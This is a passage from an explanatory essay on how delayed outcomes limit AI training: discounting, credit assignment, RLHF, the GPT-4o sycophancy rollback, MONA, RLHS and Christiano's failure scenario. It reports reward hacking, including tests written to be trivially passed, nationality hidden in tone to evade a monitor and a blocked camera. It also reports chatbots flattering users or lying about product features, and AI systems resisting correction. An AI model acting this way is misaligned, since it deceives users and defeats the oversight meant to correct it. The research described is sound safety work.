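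The horizon in real time depends on both γ and the length of a step. OpenAI trained a system to play Dota 2, a team strategy game that can last tens of thousands of steps of 0.133 seconds each. With γ at 0.9993, the system's horizon was about three minutes, and a reward ten minutes away counted for about 4% of its value. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that when the researchers resumed training with longer horizons, the system beat its earlier version more often, although the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

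### Why engineers discount anyway

In a task with no natural end, a policy that earns 2 at every step is better than one that earns 1, but without a discount both have infinite returns. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the returns are 200 and 100.

Discounting also reduces noise. Suppose the reward at each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other steps. Over 10,000 steps, the undiscounted total has a standard deviation of 100, while the discounted total at γ = 0.99 has a standard deviation of about 7. The system therefore needs roughly 1/200 as many episodes to detect an effect of the same size, provided that the effect appears early enough that discounting barely shrinks it. However, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that discounting trains the system to pursue a slightly different objective from the one its designers care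 about.

*Reward Tweaking* (2020) tested a standard algorithm at several discount factors and found that it failed once the effective horizon passed 100 steps, even though the task had a fixed end. An engineer who cares about the thousandth step may therefore have to train with an effective horizon of 100 steps or fewer.

A horizon that short rules out some tasks. In the Atari game *Skiing*, the player receives the penalties for missed gates only at the end of the run. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) estimates that γ must be at least about 1 − 1/500 for a system to learn the game. With γ tuned accordingly, the paper's method outscored Agent57, an earlier system that had reached human level, and used less than 0.1% of the computation. The comparison was not entirely fair, because Agent57 had to find a suitable γ for each game by itself.

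### When a shorter horizon gives better long-run results

A short horizon can also help when a system plans with a poor model of the world. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied systems that estimate from limited data how their actions change the state, and then compute the best policy for that estimated world. The researchers scored each policy in the real environment at a fixed discount factor, γₑ, but let the system plan with a smaller one, γ. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best possible policy is no more than:

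(γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ / δ) / 2n)

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the system has observed each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be best, depending on how the world works. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

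Looking further ahead is risky because it increases the number of policies that could be best. When the discount factor γ is 0, barring ties, only one policy can be best, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. In a world with ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at least 256 of them could be best as γ approaches 1. With so many candidates, a system with little data can easily pick one that looks good only by chance.

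Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with γₑ at 0.99 and between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same pattern. Although the researchers judged every policy by its long-run return, planning less far ahead did better when the model was too poor to predict distant results.

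### Working out which action earned a reward

Raising γ gives a late reward more weight, but it doesn't show which actions led to that reward. *Agent57* (2020) describes *Skiing* as a canonical example of this difficulty, because a player has to connect one total penalty with turns taken hundreds of steps earlier.

The simplest approach is to wait until the episode ends and credit each action with the rewards that followed it. This *Monte Carlo* method is correct on average, but an action's credit also depends on chance in later events. For example, a good opening move in chess gets low credit if the player loses because of a blunder forty moves later.

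*Temporal-difference learning* does not wait for the end. The system keeps a *value function*, V(s), which predicts the return from each state s. After every step it compares its old prediction with the reward it has just received plus its prediction for the new state, s′:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then moves the old prediction part of the way towards the new estimate, where α is the learning rate:

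V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

A chess player does something similar when she loses her queen and lowers her estimate of her chances without waiting for checkmate.

The drawback is that a late reward takes many episodes to affect early predictions. Suppose a corridor of 300 steps has a reward at the far end, and all predictions start at zero. The first episode changes only the prediction for the last step, and the second also changes the prediction for the step before it. The prediction at the entrance does not change until the 300th episode. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong prediction can grow exponentially with the delay.

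*Eligibility traces* speed this up by letting each surprise correct the predictions for many earlier states at once. Each visited state gets a mark that is multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the correction is proportional to the mark. When λ is 0, only the prediction for the latest state changes, and when λ is 1, the method gives essentially the same credit as Monte Carlo. For values in between, the correction is still very small after long delays. If γ is 1 and λ is 0.9, the correction for a state ten steps before the latest one is 35% as large as the latest state's, but for a state 100 steps before, it is only about 0.003% as large.

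RUDDER instead moves the reward to the action that earned it. A neural network with a memory studies finished episodes and learns to predict the final total from the steps so far. Whenever the prediction changes, the method pays out the change as a reward at that step:

cₜ = R̂(steps 0 to t) − R̂(steps 0 to t − 1)

Suppose a player picks up a key and the predicted score rises from 2 to 8. The player immediately receives a reward of 6, although the door the key opens is hundreds of steps away. A final correction makes these rewards add up to the actual total, so the best policy stays the same.

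Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER in a small simulated world with a time bomb. If the system visits the bomb to defuse it, it has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. But each move towards the bomb brings a small immediate penalty, and each move away brings a small reward. To learn to defuse the bomb, the system has to credit the late reward to moves that were penalized when it made them. The researchers varied the delay by changing the distance to the bomb, and ran each method 100 times. RUDDER learned faster than every alternative at every delay, and its lead over a method with eligibility traces grew exponentially as the delay increased.

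RUDDER's advantage was smaller on ordinary tasks. Adding it to a standard algorithm sped up learning in 32 of 52 Atari games and slowed learning in the other 20. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the memory network handles very long sequences poorly, and that the method can assign rewards to actions that contributed nothing.

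### The value function as a surrogate

Like a surrogate index, a value function uses an early measurement, the current state, to predict a late result, the return. It can fail for the same reasons. The system learns the value function from records of an older version of the policy, and training keeps changing the policy, so a state that used to lead to success may no longer do so. If the observations omit important information, such as an opponent's hidden cards, the value function can make the same prediction for two very different situations.

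But a value function is much easier to correct than an index of nine-year employment. A system that plays ten-minute games gets the true result after ten minutes and can play thousands of games a day. Even a poor value function can therefore improve quickly, as long as the result that matters arrives by the end of the episode.

### Three separate limits on learning from late results

Suppose a company trains an AI tutor in simulated one-hour lessons and rewards it for the pupil's score on a quiz at the end of each lesson. Three problems can stop the tutor from learning to teach well, and each needs a different remedy.

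| Limit | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | The quiz score counts for almost nothing at the start of the lesson | A larger γ |
| Credit assignment | The score counts fully, but the tutor can't tell which explanation helped | A better value function or redistributed rewards |
| The end of the episode | Whether the pupil remembers the lesson next year never enters the reward | A longer episode, or an early measurement that predicts memory |

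Engineers can make good progress on discounting and credit assignment with better algorithms, but no algorithm can learn from a result it never receives. Even with γ at 1 and perfect credit assignment, the company would have to keep an episode open for a year to reward the tutor for what pupils remember a year later. If the company finishes training the tutor before then, it can use the result only to train a later one.

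### Why language models often train without a discount

Language models write in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, and training often treats each token as an action. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes with the final token, when a program checks the answer. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes γ = 1 as common practice in this kind of training. According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), this is meant to avoid penalising long answers relative to short ones.

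Even a mild discount would have a large effect at these lengths. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from a hard US mathematics competition. At γ = 0.9999, the reward for a correct answer would count about a tenth as much at the first token as at the last.

Without a discount, the horizon is the end of the episode. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, which ends in success, failure or a time-out. A programming agent's episode might end when its code passes a set of tests. A reward at that point counts in full for every action since the start, but a bug that appears two years later doesn't count. Engineers can make episodes longer, but each attempt then uses more resources and they can run fewer in the same time. The school authority in the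 reading-course example faced the same choice between a few slow rounds and many quick ones.

Removing the discount does not solve credit assignment. GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in those two gets +0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. False starts in a correct answer therefore get the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

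Assigning credit to a whole answer can still work better than using a poor surrogate to credit each step. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a value function that predicted success at each token of long mathematical solutions. Its predictions distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones only near the end, too late to be much use for judging earlier steps. They replaced it with a method that treats the whole answer as a single action and predicts only how likely the model is to solve the question. Across five mathematics tests, a small model averaged 48.1% after training with this method, compared with 44.1% after training with the token-by-token value function and 45.0% before either. The token-by-token value function therefore seems to have made the small model slightly worse. It did help a larger model, raising the average from 52.5% to 56.4%, but the whole-answer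 method raised it to 58.1%.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) tries to repair the value function instead. It trains the value function before changing the policy, and sets λ to 1 for the value function's own training so that the final reward reaches the early tokens without shrinking. At the default of 0.95, a correction shrinks to less than 1% of its original size within 90 tokens.

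### How little one final reward reveals

A single reward at the end of a long episode also carries little information. If a checker reports only success or failure, and the system succeeds a share p of the time, the average information in one result is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. H reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the system succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99% it is 0.08 bits, because almost every result is the expected one.

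In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. For most of pre-training, the model receives about 3 bits of information per token. A reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward receives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half needs a million tokens, which means less than 1 bit per million. Training on such tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of computation. Ord also quotes Steve Newman's observation that month-long projects would provide "one bit of learning per month".

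These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord cautions that they may matter less than they seem to. A checker that gives partial marks can provide more than 1 bit. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always useful for the task, while much of pre-training goes into predicting less relevant details, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Reinforcement learning had clearly worked in mathematics and programming by the time Ord wrote. He explains this by saying that it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and he expects fewer gains in areas that a company did not train on.

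Scarce information has not stopped progress on longer tasks so far. Chen and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of task models can complete has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations. A company can also run many attempts at once. A thousand copies of a system working on month-long projects could provide up to 1,000 bits a month, but the company would still have to wait a month before it could use the first results to improve the policy.

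### Giving credit within a long task

Researchers have responded mostly by creating rewards for intermediate steps. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models published between January 2024 and July 2026. Many use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

One way to obtain such scores is to stop partway through a solution, have the model finish it several times from that point, and count how often it succeeds. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a certain step, but only one of eight succeeds from just after it, the step was probably a mistake, even if it looked reasonable. This method provides feedback on individual steps instead of only on the final result, but it requires generating all the extra continuations.

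Resetting works less well for agents that act in the world. A programmer can reset a test website but can't unsend an email to a customer. Without a reset, researchers have to judge an action from records, which may leave out something that affected the result. Zhang proves that in such cases the same data can fit a world in which the action helped and another in which it did equal harm, so analyzing the data can't show which is true.

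*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for individual steps. It adjusts the mixture at each step according to how improbable the model's own response was, an easily computed proxy for how critical the decision is. Of the methods compared, it had the highest average success rates on two standard tests, one of simulated household tasks and one of online shopping. The tasks in both are short compared with a day of programming work, so the result provides little evidence about much longer delays.

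Scores for intermediate steps are proxies, and a model can learn to raise them without solving more problems. Zhang describes the concern that a model rewarded for the sum of its step scores can add safe steps that contribute nothing. To address this, a method called PURE scores a partial solution by the worst step expected to follow, so good-looking steps can't make up for a bad one. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, warn that developers may train and test agents with step scores that share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent will learn the wrong thing and still do well on the test.

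### MONA and the case for short horizons

Training with longer horizons can also lead a system to learn harmful behavior. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, in which an early action looks harmless but allows a later one to earn a high reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose preventing these multi-step hacks by shortening the horizon.

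MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. During training, each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. To avoid producing a short-sighted system, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action seems likely to be later on:

Ordinary training maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA maximises r₀ + a₀

Here a₀ is the overseer's approval of the current action. The overseer has to predict how useful the action will be without seeing its results. The system can then learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

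In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on their correctness, not their thoroughness. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the model's code earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.5 and 1.9, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA leaves the code's reward out when it evaluates the test-writing step, so both kinds of tests score 0.9 and the model has no incentive to write trivial ones.

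The real experiment followed this pattern. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on held-out, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

In a second test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, and the monitor detected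 almost none of this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where the system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but a system that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original study's published data, that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases. With MONA there was no hacking, and the system did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons and found that longer ones made hacking more likely.

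These tests are far simpler than real work. The tasks with language models had only two steps, and the researchers had to tell the programming model it was a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user.

The method depends on the overseer's approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with whatever result a fixed copy of the decision-making model reached from the rewritten application. Hacking returned, because the approval now depended on an outcome that the system could influence. Heath tried approval from a trained classifier instead of a perfect overseer. The best version produced no hacking, but the system did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, so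 the system may have had too little training.

MONA also has a drawback even when approval works well, because a system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would probably have prevented it from learning that move. This restriction would have no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but it is easier to justify when the reward is a poor measure of what people want. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still detect and correct, and proposed it for much more capable systems.

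When outcomes come late, approval has one advantage over ordinary rewards, because the overseer can consider results that will arrive after the episode ends. A senior programmer can reject code that passes every test because she expects it to be hard to change in five years. Her approval is then a surrogate whose accuracy depends on her foresight. If she corrected it by rewarding the system for how its own code turned out, she would restore the incentive to manipulate outcomes, which MONA was meant to remove.

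## Chat assistants trained on immediate approval

MONA depends on an overseer who thinks ahead before approving an action. Chat assistants learn partly from more casual approval, such as when a user presses a thumbs-up button on a reply she likes. A user who gets advice about a quarrel with her sister may not find out for months whether it was good, and by then nobody will ask her to rate it again. In April 2025, OpenAI gave this kind of approval more influence over ChatGPT and had to withdraw the new version within days.

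### How ratings train a chatbot

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each reply a score, r, that fits these choices, usually by assuming that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The chatbot then practises writing replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

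Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply to a frank one, so the flattering reply gets a score about 0.41 higher. A chatbot that maximises the score will flatter everyone, including people who prefer frankness. Companies usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting behaviour, which weakens this effect, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong habit in the chatbot.

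### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received some that celebrated hunger.

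The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

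Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's launch process didn't test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the model. The user test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad.

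By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The problem was noticed quickly because the flattery was crude enough for users to recognise in a single conversation.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A few days later, the company also promised to test for flattery before launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. These changes are sensible, but neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. A user who never discovers that some advice was bad may stay satisfied with it for years.

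### Experiments on flattering advice

Milder flattery can win approval without provoking complaints. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts selected from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that the writer was at fault in every selected post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

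The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how the "justified" group differed from the "unjustified" group. The ratings of the chatbot come from an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

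| Measure | Difference with the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

One possible reason is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person, and how that person might see things, less often.

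There was no agreed verdict on these participants' conflicts, so some of them may have been right not to apologise. The other two experiments avoided this problem by asking participants to imagine being the person Reddit readers had blamed in an invented or adapted dispute. A flattering reply had larger effects in these experiments, raising participants' belief that they were in the right by 62% in one and 43% in the other. Telling them that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference.

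The comparison in the live experiment was also rather extreme. The researchers instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so participants may have disliked its harshness more than they liked the other chatbot's flattery. A balanced adviser might have scored as well as the flatterer. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised or the relationship recovered. Willingness to apologise is a surrogate for these outcomes, although a more relevant one than the user's opinion of the chatbot.

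### Rating advice after its consequences

A company could ask users to rate advice again once they know how it turned out. This is *hindsight evaluation*, judging an action after some of its consequences are known or have been simulated. Real consequences take time, and exposing people to some of them for training would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulated them.

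Their main task was shopping advice. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The chatbot can see a table of the televisions' prices and features, but the customer has to ask. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one

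A customer who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 therefore scores 0.8.

Under ordinary RLHF, the rater judged each conversation as soon as it ended. Satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Under the researchers' method, RLHS, the rater judged the conversation only after a simulated customer had decided what to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement. During training, a larger language model played the customer, the rater and the simulator of outcomes.

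Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who gave one rating before learning the outcome and another afterwards. Those who had bought something could also return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
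| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people in each group, a gap of 0.05 in the immediate ratings could easily arise by chance. A company that measured only those ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good.

The method works because a lie can change what a rater expects but can't change the simulated product. Suppose a good purchase earns a rating of 5, a bad one earns 1, and honest advice that none of the televisions is suitable earns 3. A rater who believes a lie that one is suitable gives it 5. If a simulator checks the purchase instead, and wrongly shows a suitable television one time in five whatever the chatbot said, the lie earns an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8, which is less than the 3 for honesty. Honesty earns more as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time.

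Errors that favour particular advice are more dangerous. If the simulator overestimates how long one brand lasts, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand without lying about its features. Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation stops the chatbot's persuasion from affecting the simulator's predictions, but doesn't make them accurate.

Training on shopping conversations also affected how the model handled other subjects. On four tests of how well models avoid making things up, its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after ordinary RLHF. Training with hindsight produced a much smaller improvement on a test of flattery.

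### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

Training on immediate ratings can also make a chatbot answer before asking for details it needs. Someone who asks for an article about optimism may not say who will read it or what tone it should have. A person rating the first reply will often prefer a complete draft to a question, even if the question would have prevented several rounds of corrections.

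Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward a reply for its estimated effect on the whole conversation. After the chatbot writes a reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation several times, and the reward is the average score of the results:

Reward for reply m = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)

R is a score for how well the conversation achieved the user's goal, plus a score for how engaging another model judged it to be, minus a penalty for length. The penalty matters because a chatbot rewarded only for engagement could learn to keep people talking.

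The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user and looked one, two or three turns ahead. In a document-writing task, all three settings worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, and looking further ahead generally helped. The best approach overall reached 16.5% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for an untrained model told to ask more questions, and 13% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 11%. The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is a relative gain averaged over three tasks, and the absolute improvements are modest.

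In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the new method also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Asking a good question early takes a little time but helps later in the same conversation, and the method can reward this kind of delayed benefit.

### Limits of simulated consequences

Both methods predict outcomes instead of waiting for them. They assume that a language model can imitate how people decide, react and judge the results. The human studies support this assumption for choosing a television and writing a document, but these are unusually easy cases. To simulate the outcome of buying a television, the model only has to look up whether the television has 8K resolution, but it has nothing comparable to look up when someone is deciding whether to leave a job or forgive a friend.

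The horizons are also very short. CollabLLM looks at most three turns ahead, and RLHS ends when the customer learns whether the product is suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period. The four-week trial of ChatGPT followed people for much longer but was still too short to detect slow harm.

A company could use a simulator to predict a user's life five years after a conversation, but it would have to wait five years to check the prediction. By then, it would learn only how accurate the simulator had been for an old chatbot and its users. The surrogate index has the same problem. Simulations of the next few months are more promising, because a company could compare them with follow-up surveys and correct the simulator several times a year.

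### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human preferences, thinks the problem of delayed results could extend far beyond chatbots. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society that gradually loses the ability to pursue anything it can't measure quickly.

Christiano starts by distinguishing goals people can reach by trial and error from goals that require them to understand why an action should lead to a good outcome. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants requires that understanding, because nobody can try a thousand answers and count the good societies that result. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported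 satisfaction and helping them live well.

Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful because a computer can try far more strategies than a person can. The reading courses in the worked example show why this favours goals with quick feedback. Testing a thousand courses at once instead of ten adds about 1.7 standard deviations to the expected gain from each round. If the gains accumulate across rounds, a goal with weekly feedback gets this extra gain 520 times in ten years, while a goal with ten-year feedback gets it once.

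The next premise is that careful reasoning about goals with slow feedback may still improve, but less than systems that learn by trial and error. If so, those systems gain influence. Companies find more ways to profit by manipulating customers, and police forces find more ways to make citizens feel safe without making them safer. People correct the worst measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated to understand. Correcting it then also depends on trial and error, with its own easily measured targets.

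Christiano expects people to keep getting richer for some time while this happens, which would make it hard for them to agree that anything was wrong. He presents this as the form a failure would probably take, but in a comment below the essay he wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

The AI safety research described earlier fits the contrast between quick and slow goals, since AI did much better at reducing faults it could measure quickly than at judging research proposals. But this comparison covers only two tasks in one field.

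### Whether reputation and prices protect the long run

Companies already have reasons to care about long-term results. A company whose chatbot is known for bad advice will lose customers, and its share price depends on profits that investors expect many years from now. Google showed fewer mobile ads for this kind of reason, and OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could lead to similar restraint.

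Reputation deters harm only if customers can connect the harm with the product. A woman who follows a chat assistant's flattering advice and loses touch with her sister will probably blame her sister, because many other things happened between them. Investors have no better way to observe that kind of harm, and share prices can't reflect harm that investors don't foresee.

A company's long-run interests can also differ from its customers'. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, so a company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with a measure of retention might still reward flattery. But people's answers after one conversation are weak evidence of what they will do over a year, and they may tire of praise. Competition should push companies to remove flattery that annoys users, but it gives companies much less reason to remove flattery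 that users enjoy and that slowly harms them.

### Whether AI will improve foresight too

The premise that careful reasoning will fall behind is probably the most doubtful part of the argument. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that people could use more capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Tobias Baumann added that organisations already pursue what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong with the machine learning of the time, and that AI need not always be better at goals that are easy to measure.

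Language models have since made the objection stronger. They are first trained on a huge amount of human writing, which includes what people have learned over generations about raising children, maintaining buildings and running institutions. A model can use this knowledge without having to rediscover it over another generation. AI systems also now forecast events a few months away about as well as professional forecasters.

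However, a model that can predict what would help someone in the long run may still have no incentive to tell them. If people approve of advice because it sounds wise, training on their approval will favour advice that sounds wise. RLHS gives some reason for optimism, because the same kind of model that learned to deceive customers learned to be honest when its training included a simulation of what happened next. Better predictions can therefore improve the training signal as well as the advice, if companies use them for both. But companies can easily test whether better predictions increase sales, while it may take decades to learn whether they improved people's lives.

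### Whether people repair bad measures

When a measure produces an absurd result, people usually stop using it. Around 1950, the mathematician George Dantzig tried to choose his own diet with an optimization method he had invented. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he changed the problem, and after several more failures he gave up on the method. OpenAI was almost as quick to correct an update that made its chat assistant flatter users. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, expected people with reasonably trustworthy AI to use it to reverse most manipulation of this kind. If they had already lost the power to do so, he expected them to lose nearly all control, and he thought a stable state in between was unlikely.

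Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives five reasons why repair might come too late:

- A company or country that gives up a harmful measure may lose to competitors that keep it.
- People who profit from the measure lobby against reform.
- The figures keep improving, so people disagree about whether there is a problem.
- Society comes to depend on AI systems and loses the skills to replace them.
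- The systems themselves resist correction, because it would lower their scores.

Most of these have precedents that don't involve AI. Clarke's closest analogy is the colonisation of New Zealand, where each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns because tribes without guns were devastated by their neighbours. Together, these trades helped the British gain control of the country. Such cases show that sensible people can fail to correct a harmful course, but Clarke chose them to illustrate failure and suggests also looking for cases where people corrected course despite the same pressures.

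Many such problems have been partly fixed. Doctors stopped prescribing two heart drugs to patients like those in the trial that showed the drugs were dangerous, and the oil industry adopted better safety indicators after Texas City. In both cases, people acted after deaths they could count and link to a cause. Chatbots may cause harm that is more widespread and harder to trace, while users become less willing to give them up, as METR found with programmers.

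When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it removed the flattery that users had complained about, but milder flattery remained common. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5, a version of GPT-4o from before that update, and nine other models. On average, the models sided with about half of the people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. People in the experiments rated flattering responses as better advice.

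## Bankers' deferred pay and clawbacks

An employer who doesn't want to reward people for early results alone can hold back part of their pay until later results are known (*deferral*), or take back pay if later results show they didn't earn it (*clawback*). After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the UK and many other countries required banks to do both. They hoped bankers would take more care over risks that develop slowly if their own money still depended on how those risks turned out.

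### Yearly bonuses for risks that mature later

Suppose a banker makes risky loans that earn her bank £10 million a year for four years and lose £80 million in the fifth. If her bonus is 10% of each year's profit, she collects £4 million. The bank loses £40 million over the five years, before counting her bonuses. She returns nothing in the fifth year, and by then she may work somewhere else.

Two regulators oversee pay at British banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for the banks' soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for how they treat customers and markets. The regulators' *CP16/24* (2024) counts pay that rewarded short-term profits among the causes of the 2008 crisis. As an example of an even longer delay, it cites the fines and compensation claims that banks faced between 2011 and 2017 for misconduct over payment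 protection insurance, which covers a borrower's repayments. The activities in question had been underway at least a decade earlier.

### How the UK rules tightened and then loosened

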